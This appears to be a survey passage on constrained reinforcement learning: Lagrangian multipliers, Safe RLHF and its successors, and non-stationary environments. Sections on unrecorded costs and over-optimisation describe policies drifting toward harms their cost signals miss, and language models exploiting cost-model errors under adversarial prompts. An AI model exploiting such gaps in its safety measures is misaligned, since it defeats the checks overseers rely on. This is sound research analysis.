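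Second, ALaM replaces dual ascent with supervised regression. The multiplier should match the penalty weight just applied to the policy, so the target for each state is max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), which is 2 in the example. Every 200 policy updates, the algorithm takes five small steps to fit the network to these targets. The first step points in the same direction as dual ascent wherever the target is positive, because the gap between target and output is ρF. If the targets stay fixed, the later steps can correct the first step's effects on neighbouring states.

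Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and compared it with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds. ALaM with SAC had the best overall combination of return and cost. The earlier multiplier network oscillated severely, and a version of ALaM that kept dual ascent also oscillated, but less. The learned multipliers around obstacles increased with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

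But the experiments don't show that the policies are safe in every state. The constraint was relaxed to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. This permits a 10% chance of an imminent unsafe step or, because of discounting, an unsafe step that is certain to happen but 230 steps away. The reported costs are averages over episodes, so we can't tell from them whether any policy behaves like B.

The convergence proof assumes that the return is concave and F is convex in the policy, and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly. Proofs for a single expected cost get this convexity from occupancy measures, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't. The proof also assumes that the environment is deterministic and only the starting state varies.

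### Where expected cost is enough

Expected cost is a good measure of harms that add up, such as wear on the motors in Tessler and colleagues' experiments. Over 10,000 episodes, A and B would each have a total cost of about 200,000, and B's total would typically vary by only 7%. If the cost stands for electricity, the person paying the bill has little reason to prefer A.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The car's energy use also needs a stricter, per-episode limit, because charge left over from one trip doesn't help when the car is stranded on another.

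Expected cost is also much easier to work with because it is linear in the occupancy measure, and the proof of zero duality gap requires this linearity. The probability of a bad episode and the mean cost of the worst episodes are not linear in the occupancy measure.

A limit on expected cost gives the strongest guarantee when the budget is zero. If costs can't be negative and their expected total is zero, an episode has zero cost with probability one, since any violation with a positive probability would raise the average. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) note in *AutoCost* that a zero limit is therefore equivalent to safety in every state. This also holds with discounting, because every step still has a positive weight. The guarantee covers the harm that the cost function records in the modelled environment.

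### Why a zero budget is hard to train with

When the budget is zero, the excess can never be negative, so λ can rise but not fall, as *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. Accidents early in training therefore raise the penalty permanently, even if the policy later becomes safe. A zero budget also violates Slater's condition, so the usual bound on λ* no longer applies. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports that Lagrangian training is unstable and performs poorly in this setting. Some methods cap the multiplier, as *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does for its per-state multipliers, but a cap also limits how strongly the algorithm can discourage violations.

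He et al. trained PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Safety Gym with very low cost limits. Both brought the average cost down to a limit of 0.5, but neither eliminated violations when the limit was zero. Negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. CPO reached zero violations with a limit of −1, but its reward fell sharply.

Sparse costs were part of the problem. A robot that incurs a cost only inside a hazard zone learns little from the many steps just outside it. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding a cost for every step toward a hazard let PPO-Lagrangian come close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward, but it greatly reduced CPO's reward.

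They therefore searched automatically for an additional cost that would suit both algorithms. In each generation, they trained both algorithms with each of 50 candidate cost functions, kept the best 10%, and altered these at random to produce the next generation. With the resulting cost, the trained policies had no violations in any of the test environments, and their rewards were comparable to those of the original methods. Such a result can't establish that the probability of a violation is zero, because even after 1,000 episodes without a violation, a true rate of 0.3% would remain plausible.

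## Costs that do not record the harm

A policy with a cost of zero in every episode can still do harm, because the cost includes only what the designers' code, sensors or models record. Safety Gym's robot, for example, can hit the vase without adding to the cost. A smaller budget doesn't protect the vase, and neither does a tail-risk constraint, since both limit the same recorded cost.

Cost and harm can come apart in several ways:

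- Nobody wrote code for the hazard, as with the vase.
- The cost arrives too late. A driving simulator that records a cost only on impact gives no sign of danger while the car is heading for a barrier.
- A sensor misses the event. A robot arm with contact sensors only in its gripper records nothing when its elbow hits someone.
- A learned model of harm gives the wrong score, especially on inputs unlike those it learned from.

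### Why optimisation widens the gap

Suppose the two-route example (returns of 30 and 20, costs of 50 and 0) also has a third route, with a return of 28 and a recorded cost of 0, that avoids the hazard zone but breaks a vase. A robot trained without a constraint takes the short route and breaks no vases. With a budget of 25, the best policy splits its runs evenly between the short route and the vase route, for an average return of 29. It meets the constraint exactly but breaks a vase in half its runs. With a budget of 0, the best policy breaks a vase in every run.

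Raising λ doesn't deter the robot from the vase route, because λ multiplies that route's recorded cost, which is zero. The vase route scores higher than the detour at every λ, and once λ passes 0.04 it also scores higher than the short route, so a heavier penalty pushes the robot towards the unrecorded harm.

With a learned cost model, optimisation also favours answers whose harm the model underestimates. Suppose 20 answers to a question are equally harmful, and the model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the lowest score is the one whose harm the model underestimates most, and its score is on average 1.87 below the true value. Training has a similar effect because it makes low-scoring answers more likely, and it can eventually produce answers unlike any in the cost model's training data. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

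### Warning before a collision

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to give PPO-Lagrangian earlier warning in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that records a cost only when the car collides. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description, to compare simulator frames with descriptions of good driving and of imminent crashes. A match with good driving added a small bonus to the reward, and the average match with the crash descriptions over a training round entered the update of λ. The recorded cost stayed the same.

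The table shows the share of test episodes with a cost above 100, four times the budget. Bullet is a separate simulator in which a car has to reach a goal among hazards.

| Setting | Training runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive, Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
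| MetaDrive, Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

CLIP helped on Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, but the size of the gain is uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same settings, the rate on Hard differed by 8.2 points. Some of the gain may come from cars that hardly drove. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% without it. The increase on Easy comes from only three runs per method, too few for their exact statistical test to confirm it.

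They found no evidence that CLIP's scores gave early warning of collisions. On a simulated racetrack, they checked whether the scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before contact. A useful warning score would be higher before a collision than at other times in more than half of comparisons. The danger score was higher in only 20% to 46%, depending on the test. They did not run this check in MetaDrive, so an early signal there remains possible.

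The danger score also had almost no influence on λ. Removing it from the recorded updates changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run. A better image model wouldn't have solved this, because λ receives one average per 20,000 steps, which would discard the timing of even perfect collision predictions.

The racetrack results also show how a low cost can mislead. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed any of the route's seven stages, and average cost rose almost in step with distance travelled, so a policy could lower its cost just by moving less.

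A designer can instead make the cost predictive. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm inside a learned video simulator. A small network takes the current scene and the next eight proposed movements, and estimates the probability that each movement will cause contact with an obstacle. The cost of a run is the mean of its 16 highest estimates, with a budget of 0.2. On the benchmark level used for training, the share of runs that finished the task without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

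This cost arrives in time, but the constraint depends on the network's accuracy. The network learned from simulated runs, half of them with collisions, but the data for adapting the system to a real robot contained only collision-free demonstrations. If the network fails to recognise a real hazard, the robot can hit it while the policy stays within the budget.

### How Safe RLHF works

A designer can't define harmful text by coordinates, as with a hazard zone, so the cost usually has to be learned. The standard way to train language models on human judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost model and a Lagrange multiplier. The policy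 is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. The reward and cost models score the completed response.

The method has four steps:

1. **Collect separate labels.** Crowdworkers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations and self-harm. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous question can win the first ranking and lose the second.
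2. **Train a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings.** The probability that people prefer response A to response B is modelled as 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.
3. **Train a cost model, C, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.** The rankings teach the model which response is worse. The labels fix the zero point, because the model treats 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that a response is harmful. A positive score therefore means "probably harmful".
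4. **Train the language model with PPO and adjust λ.** λ sets the weights of reward and cost as in PPO-Lagrangian. A further penalty for drifting from the starting model limits over-optimisation. A moving average of recent scores gives the mean cost, and the update is ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(mean cost − limit), where α is a learning rate.

If α = 0.04, the limit is −3, the multiplier λ is 1 and the mean cost is −1, then the mean cost exceeds the limit by 2 and λ rises to about 1.08. The rule changes the logarithm of λ, so λ can approach zero but never reach it.

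Dai and colleagues applied the whole procedure three times to the language model Alpaca-7B. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The drop is large, and it comes from human judgments rather than the cost model's scores. But crowdworkers also labeled the cost model's training data, so the evaluation and the cost model would both miss any harm that crowdworkers tend to overlook.

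The adaptive λ seems to have contributed to Safe RLHF's improvements. Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, the extreme penalties improved one objective at the expense of the other, and penalties of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. The grid was coarse, so a better fixed value may exist.

The cost model itself made many mistakes. In the third round, it correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe and identified the more harmful response in 74% of pairs. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only about two thirds of the time, so some of these errors reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. Because these accuracy figures come from labelled test responses, they don't show how well the model scores the responses that further training makes more common.

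### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues start from a stricter constraint, which requires C to be at most zero for every response to every prompt. Because this is hard to enforce with RL, they limit the mean of C instead.

Unlike the robot's cost, C can be negative, so the negative scores of safe answers can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. If every safe answer scores −s and every harmful answer scores h, a limit of −3 on the average score allows up to (s − 3)/(s + h) of the answers to be harmful.

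| Score of safe answers | Score of harmful answers | Largest harmful share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 12.5% |
| −5 | 5 | 20% |
| −8 | 4 | 42% |
| −10 | 2 | 58% |

The credit for lower scores has little to do with real safety. A score of −5 already means a 99.3% probability that the answer is harmless, and −10 means 99.995%. If the safe answers' scores fall from −5 to −10, users gain almost nothing, but the limit then allows 47% of all answers to be harmful ones with a score of 5, up from 20%.

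For a given λ, a harmful answer scores higher under the objective whenever its lead in helpfulness exceeds λ times its extra cost. Harmful answers would therefore be concentrated on the prompts where dangerous detail makes an answer look most useful. Adding many harmless prompts to the training mix would also lower the mean cost without making any dangerous answer safer.

The final Safe RLHF model gave harmful answers 2.45% of the time, far below the table's worst cases, but the constraint didn't guarantee this. A designer could remove the credit for safe answers by counting every negative score as zero, or by limiting the share of answers that the cost model classifies as harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* also gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet even the average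 constraint.

### Three successors and their judges

Later methods still measure helpfulness and harm separately but combine the measures differently. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) replaces the RL step with direct training on preference pairs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a new cost model and a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which applies the penalty when the model is in use, without retraining it.

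The table shows which cost model each method used and who judged the results. The Beaver models are the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released, and BeaverTails is the dataset whose labelling scheme they followed.

| Work | Language model | Data | Cost model used by the method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | About 27,000 preference pairs from Safe RLHF | Beaver "unified" cost model, in the adaptive version only | Beaver v1.0 models, GPT-4 |
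| Pandit and colleagues | Same training setup as Safe RLHF | 2,500 labelled responses for the cost model | Their own classifier | People; their own classifier for adversarial prompts |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B | BeaverTails | Their own | Beaver "unified" models, GPT-4o-mini |

Only the adversarial test by Pandit and colleagues used the method's own cost model as the judge. But a Beaver model isn't fully independent of another Beaver model, or of one trained on BeaverTails, because training on similar labels can lead to similar mistakes.

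### Preference optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Du and colleagues extend it to constraints using a property of the best policy for a given λ:

β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) − λc(y) + a constant

Here π(y) is the probability of response y, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting from that model. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Du and colleagues first train a model on the helpfulness pairs and use its probabilities in place of r. They then train a second model on the harmlessness pairs. Their method takes two models, whereas Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and the language model.

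They tested fixed values of λ from 1 to 4 and an adaptive version, which trained the λ = 2 model for another 20 steps. On Safe RLHF's test prompts, the fixed version with λ = 3 had a mean cost of −10.6 and a mean reward of 0.14. The adaptive version, with its chosen limit of 1.495, did worse on both measures, with a mean cost of 3.05 and a mean reward of −9.96. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the adaptive update greatly improved performance. The adaptive results also look unstable, since relaxing the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the reward by 5.7 points.

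A limit of 1.495 is also very permissive, since that score corresponds to an 82% probability of harm on Dai and colleagues' scale. The final Safe RLHF model still did better than both versions on these prompts in evaluations by the Beaver models and GPT-4.

The convergence theorem is relevant to over-optimisation because its bound on the constraint violation loosens when the policy produces responses that the preference data cover poorly. A learned cost is least reliable on those responses. Du and colleagues propose collecting new human comparisons for them during training, and prove a bound for this version that doesn't depend on the original data's coverage.

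Other work learns directly from human feedback, without a reward model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two such algorithms converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also requires every policy run during training to meet the harmlessness constraints with high probability. Both approaches still rely on people to recognise harm.

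### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model learns too much from rankings, that it reacts to alarming words regardless of meaning, and that adjusting λ guarantees safety only on average across training.

In the loss function that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the safety labels of both responses. Five responses give ten comparisons and 20 label terms, and adding responses doesn't make the labels count for less. This undermines the argument that comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero because five responses have ten comparisons but only five safety labels.

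The evidence for the second objection is stronger. Pandit and colleagues used both cost models to score Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. Experts then checked the responses each model marked safe.

| Cost model | Marked safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues' | 786 | 714 | 72 |

Safe RLHF's cost model labelled only 86 of at least 714 safe responses as safe. This is far worse than the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported, perhaps because the new prompts often mention sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons. Such false alarms make a language model less helpful. The new cost model produced far fewer of them, but experts disagreed with about 9% of its "safe" labels, roughly the same share as for Safe RLHF's model.

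Pandit and colleagues also replace the Lagrangian with

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d)

and keep λ fixed. A policy under the limit no longer earns a bonus, which removes the kind of tie that made a fixed λ unreliable earlier. In the original two-route example with λ = 0.3 and a budget of 25, always taking the short route scores 22.5, the detour 20 and an even mixture 25, so the mixture wins outright.

The "certifiable" guarantee holds because, if rewards lie between 0 and R, breaking the constraint can gain at most R, so a penalty of λ = R/ε keeps the best policy's excess over the limit to at most ε. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ has to be 100. But the guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy for this objective, and Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ chosen by experiment. The guarantee also covers only the mean score. However, their scores run from 0 to 1, which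 limits how much safe answers can offset harmful ones. If the mean is at most 0.1, at most 20% of answers can score 0.5 or more.

People compared the new model's responses with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. The new model won 677 comparisons for harmlessness, lost 455 and tied 40. For helpfulness, it won 602, lost 503 and tied 67. Because the cost model and the penalty changed together, these results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

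### Choosing among finished answers

Chittepu and colleagues' simplest method samples 20 answers from a fixed language model and returns the one with the highest r − λc. To choose λ, they score 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. In theory, the mean cost can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. They then use a slightly higher value in case these prompts are unrepresentative.

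The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Limit on mean cost | λ | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | No feasible value | – |

The method met every feasible limit, and λ rose steeply near the lowest cost it could reach. But a given limit doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost model on rankings alone, which leaves its zero point arbitrary. They set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two starting models had different costs. A limit chosen this way depends on the starting model's behavior, so a user can't infer from it how many harmful answers to expect.

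The main comparison used other judges and 1,024 new prompts. The Beaver models judged Llama's answers highly harmful at λ = 0 and much less harmful at the calibrated value of 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's judgments differed little between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, so they may have reflected general quality. Yet its harmlessness ratings did improve with λ for three other methods, which apply the penalty while the model is writing, so the judge could detect some effects of a larger penalty. Another possibility is that selecting the lowest-cost answers partly exploited errors that the method's cost model shares with the Beaver models. Human labels for the same answers could help settle the question.

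### Unfamiliar and adversarial prompts

Safe RLHF's low rate of harmful answers was measured partly on adversarial prompts. Before the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues attacked the current model, added the prompts that exposed weaknesses to the training set, and held out 10% of each phase's prompts for evaluation. The final test therefore included new prompts, but they came from the same attackers and period of work as the training prompts.

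Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's model and their own on 120 adversarial prompts that neither had seen in training. Their cost model classified 98 of the Safe RLHF model's answers (82%) as unsafe, and 14 of their own model's (12%). The 12% figure is less reliable because they had optimised their model against the same cost model, so over-optimisation could hide harm from it. Human evaluators also preferred their model in comparisons that included adversarial prompts, but by a much smaller margin.

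The 82% figure for Safe RLHF is not directly comparable with Dai and colleagues' 2.45%, because the prompts were different and Pandit and colleagues count any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent purpose. Still, the gap is large enough that a low rate on one set of prompts is weak evidence about prompts designed to get around the training. Pandit and colleagues warn that their own model may not stay safe as such prompts evolve.

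All these experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Safe RLHF's training also covered only single exchanges, so its cost model never scored a harm that builds up over several harmless-looking replies.

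## The assumption that the environment does not change

The convergence proofs described so far assume that the environment does not change. But attackers invent new prompts when the old ones stop working, so a language model soon receives inputs that its designers never saw. Robots also face changes, such as worn joints, rearranged floors and different weather.

### What has to stay the same

An environment is *stationary* if four things never change: the probability of each next state after a given state and action, the reward function, the cost function, and the distribution of starting states. Objects in a stationary environment can still move. Safety Gym rearranges its hazard zones in every episode, but it is stationary because it draws each layout from the same distribution.

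Whether the environment changes also depends on what the state includes. Suppose rain makes a floor slippery. If the state leaves out the rain, the same push has different results on wet and dry days, so the transition probabilities change. If the state includes the rain, and rain comes and goes with fixed probabilities, one set of transition probabilities covers both wet and dry days.

The environment can change during training, between training and use, or during use. If it changes between training and use, a frozen policy faces conditions it never learned from, which the next section covers. An agent that keeps learning, or at least keeps updating λ, can respond to later changes, but only after it has measured some of the extra cost they cause. The rest of this section is about agents that keep learning.

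### Where the proofs use the assumption

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, write a separate constrained problem for each episode, with its own dual function D(λ) and best multiplier λ*. In a stationary environment these functions are identical, so every update of λ descends the same function and progress accumulates. If the environment changes, the next update descends a different function, whose minimum may lie in the opposite direction. They point out that earlier bounds on constraint violation relied on the dynamics and rewards being the same in every episode.

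The algorithm also uses past costs as evidence about present ones, both in λ and in the cost critic. After the environment changes, some of that evidence is out of date, but the standard update still gives it full weight.

The best λ can change even if the danger stays the same. In the two-route example (returns of 30 and 20, costs of 50 and 0, a budget of 25), λ* is 0.2. Suppose congestion cuts the detour's return to 10. The short route now returns 20 more than the detour and costs 50 more, so λ* is 0.4. If λ is still 0.2, the return after the penalty is 20 for the short route and 10 for the detour, so the agent takes the short route every time and incurs twice the permitted cost.

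A change that makes the environment safer can have the same effect. Suppose the hazard zone shrinks, which lowers the short route's cost from 50 to 40 and leaves the returns at 30 and 20. λ* rises to 0.25. At λ = 0.2, the short route scores 22 and the detour scores 20, so the agent takes the short route every time. The average cost is now 40, up from 25 under the best policy before the change.

### How long λ takes to catch up

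Suppose a change in the environment raises the λ needed to keep the agent within budget from 1 to 5. The learning rate η is 0.035, and under the old penalty the average cost is now 40, which is 15 over budget. If the excess stays at 15, each update adds 0.035 × 15 = 0.525 to λ, so λ takes eight updates to reach 5. At 20,000 steps per update, the average cost stays over budget for 160,000 steps, or 160 episodes of the Goal task.

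In practice, the cost should fall as the penalty grows, so the excess would shrink rather than hold steady, and λ would rise more slowly. If the excess shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap in λ, then λ is only about 3.7 after eight updates, and the excess takes 20 updates, or 400,000 steps, to fall below 1. The total excess is nearly the same in both cases, because under the plain update λ can rise by 4 only if the excesses add up to 4/0.035, or about 114. A higher η reduces this total but produces the noisy penalties that Stooke and colleagues observed.

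The plain rule responds fastest to severe changes, so the lag is worst for moderate violations. An excess of 200 adds 7 to λ in one update. λ can fall only so fast, because costs can't be negative. With a budget of 25, it falls by at most 0.875 per update, so returning from 5 to 1 takes at least five updates, during which the agent is more cautious than necessary.

These figures depend on the update rule. A proportional term of 0.05, as in the earlier PID example, would add 0.75 to λ as soon as the agent measured an excess of 15. An optimiser that moved λ by 0.035 per update, as Adam does on its first step, would need about 114 updates, or 2.3 million steps. If conditions change back before λ has finished adjusting, it never reaches the right value for either set of conditions.

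### Limits on what any algorithm can promise

If rewards and costs can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both its regret and its constraint violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Regret here is the shortfall in reward against the best fixed policy in hindsight that meets the constraint on average over all episodes. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) credits the proof to Mannor and colleagues (2009).

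A variation on the two-route example shows why. In the first half of the episodes, the routes have their usual returns and costs. In the second half, both routes have a return of 20, and one of two things happens to the costs:

- **The hazard disappears.** Both routes now cost nothing. The short route's average cost over all episodes is 25, so the best fixed policy takes it every time. An agent can match that policy's return only by taking the short route in nearly every episode of the first half.
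- **The hazard spreads.** The short route still has a cost of 50, but the detour now has a cost of 25. An agent that took the short route throughout the first half can't make up for it, and its average cost is at least 37.5.

During the first half, the agent can't know which of the two futures will happen. If it takes the short route often enough to do well in the first, it will break the constraint in the second.

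Guarantees become possible when the amount of change is limited. Ding and Lavaei define a *variation budget* as the total change in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from one episode to the next. Let B be this budget plus the total change in the best policy, and let M be the number of episodes. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, where some policy satisfies the constraint by a known margin in every episode, they prove that total regret and total constraint violation grow at most in proportion to M^(2/3) × B^(1/3). If the environment switches abruptly S times, B is at most proportional to S. The bound on the average violation per episode is then proportional to (S/M)^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many episodes per switch, and it doesn't improve over time if switches continue at a constant rate.

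Their algorithm is a primal-dual method with restarts. At fixed intervals it resets the policy to choosing all actions with equal probability, and it estimates returns and costs only from recent episodes. This discards outdated data, but a real robot that went back to random actions every few thousand episodes would be dangerous after each reset.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, also use restarts and train with a slightly tighter constraint than the real one. They prove that the total violation is zero once there are enough episodes. For a problem with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and a safety margin of 1, the formula in their theorem requires more than 10⁵¹ episodes. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so the algorithm may meet the constraint far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee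 it.

In both papers, caution in one episode can cancel a violation in another. Ding and Lavaei defend this for supply chains and energy systems, where supply has to match demand only in the long run. Stradi and colleagues object that avoiding one collision does not undo an earlier one, and they count only the violations. Their bounds on regret and violation are both of order √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C is the distance between each episode's rewards and costs and those of the closest fixed environment, summed over all episodes.

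C and B are sensitive to different kinds of change. Suppose a factory rearranges its machines once, halfway through 10,000 episodes, and this counts as a change of size 1. B is small because the environment changes only once. But whichever layout is taken as the fixed environment, half the episodes differ from it by 1, so C is 5,000 and the bound of Stradi and colleagues is almost uninformative. If the environment instead differs from normal by 1 in 100 isolated episodes, C is 100, which equals √T, and the bound is about as good as in a nearly stationary environment.

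The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.

| Result | What may change | Regret | Violation | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | Rewards, costs, transitions | M^(2/3) B^(1/3) | M^(2/3) B^(1/3), net | B, and a margin by which some policy beats the constraint in every episode |
| Wei and colleagues, B known | Rewards, costs, transitions | K^(4/5) B^(1/3) | Zero net, for very large K | B; some policy must beat the constraint in every episode |
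| Wei and colleagues, B unknown | Rewards, costs, transitions | K^(8/9) B^(1/3) | Zero net, for very large K | Only that such a policy exists in every episode |
| Stradi and colleagues | Rewards and costs | √T + C | √T + C, no cancelling | C in one version, not in the other |

Ding and Lavaei's method doesn't need the margin if the agent knows how much the costs and transitions will change between restarts. They suggest that a demand forecast could provide this information in an energy system. The versions that don't need B or C try several guesses and learn which works best, so the agent doesn't have to know the amount of change. The guarantee still weakens as the change grows.

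The benchmarks differ too. Ding and Lavaei compare the agent with the best policy for each episode, as do Wei and colleagues, while Stradi and colleagues compare it with one fixed policy. These theorems, like the proofs for stationary environments, don't cover PPO-Lagrangian.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested Lagrangian methods in changing environments. Their definition of success is stricter than the one in the theorems. A policy must meet the constraints of the current task and every earlier task, and it must keep most of its earlier return. Losing an old skill while learning a new one is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

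In two of the three simulated benchmarks, a robot runs under a speed limit while its body changes every million steps. HalfCheetah loses its front or back leg and later regains it, and the four-legged Ant loses two legs at a time. In the third, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. Each task lasts two million steps. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost of each step is the mug's tilt in degrees. The cost limit is 25 in all three benchmarks, and each method runs with five random seeds.

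Safe EWC, the paper's main method, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and never adjusts that multiplier. It also uses *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which estimates how important each network weight was to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. EWC has to be told when one task ends and the next begins, as it was in the experiments.

The table gives the average results over all tasks. The costs are totals over training for each visit to a task, so they can't be compared directly with the limit of 25.

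| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost | Ant return | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 831 | 2,676 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

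The Lagrangian methods still cut PPO's cost by about 90% on the running robots. The PID version had a lower cost than the standard update on all three benchmarks, as we would expect if responding faster to change helps. But the results varied widely between seeds and tasks, and the PID version learned almost nothing on the arm.

Every method had more violations just after a task change, even though the constraint stayed the same. This was clearest for CPO on the arm, where the cost jumped when the task switched from the faucet to the button, and again when that switch was repeated. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO had forgotten how to be safe. The other constrained methods forgot less but completed far fewer tasks.

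For HalfCheetah, repairing the robot may be riskier than damaging it. Plain PPO had a cost of about 20,000 with the robot intact, but only about 900 without the front leg and 1,200 without the back leg, because a damaged robot rarely runs fast enough to break the speed limit. During a damaged phase with costs near zero, the plain update would lower λ by up to 0.85 per round at the learning rate used here. λ could therefore reach zero long before the repair and would have to rise again once the robot could break the limit. This is a conjecture, because Coursey and colleagues report returns and costs but not λ.

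The table does not show that a fixed penalty handles change better than an adaptive one. Safe EWC's penalty discourages every violation, whereas a Lagrangian method relaxes once the cost is below 25, so part of the difference may be cost that the Lagrangian agents were allowed to incur. The experiments also did not test the fixed penalty without EWC. EWC alone left HalfCheetah's cost at 6,423, so the penalty was essential, but how much EWC added to it is unknown. Finally, the constrained methods were tuned on the first task only, which is realistic for an agent facing unforeseen changes but may have put the adaptive methods at a disadvantage on later tasks.

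### Constraints that follow a forecast

In 2026, one researcher at McMaster University published three papers on forecasting how conditions will change and tightening the constraints before the extra costs occur. All three use the same main test, in which a car merges onto a motorway in the simulator highway-env. None has a Lagrangian baseline, so they can't show that forecasting beats an adaptive λ. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

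*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) introduced LILAC+, which forecasts driving conditions and adjusts the safety constraints to match. These conditions, or *context*, are the density of traffic, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the sensors. LILAC+ requires larger gaps when it forecasts worse traffic, and it becomes more cautious when the forecast change is larger than those from which the agent has safely recovered. It also spreads the remaining cost budget over the remaining steps, so 10 units with 500 steps left allow at most 0.02 per step, or less if the forecast is bad. A filter replaces any action that would break these limits.

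Over 30 runs from ten seeds, with strong changes in traffic, the results were:

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraint | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

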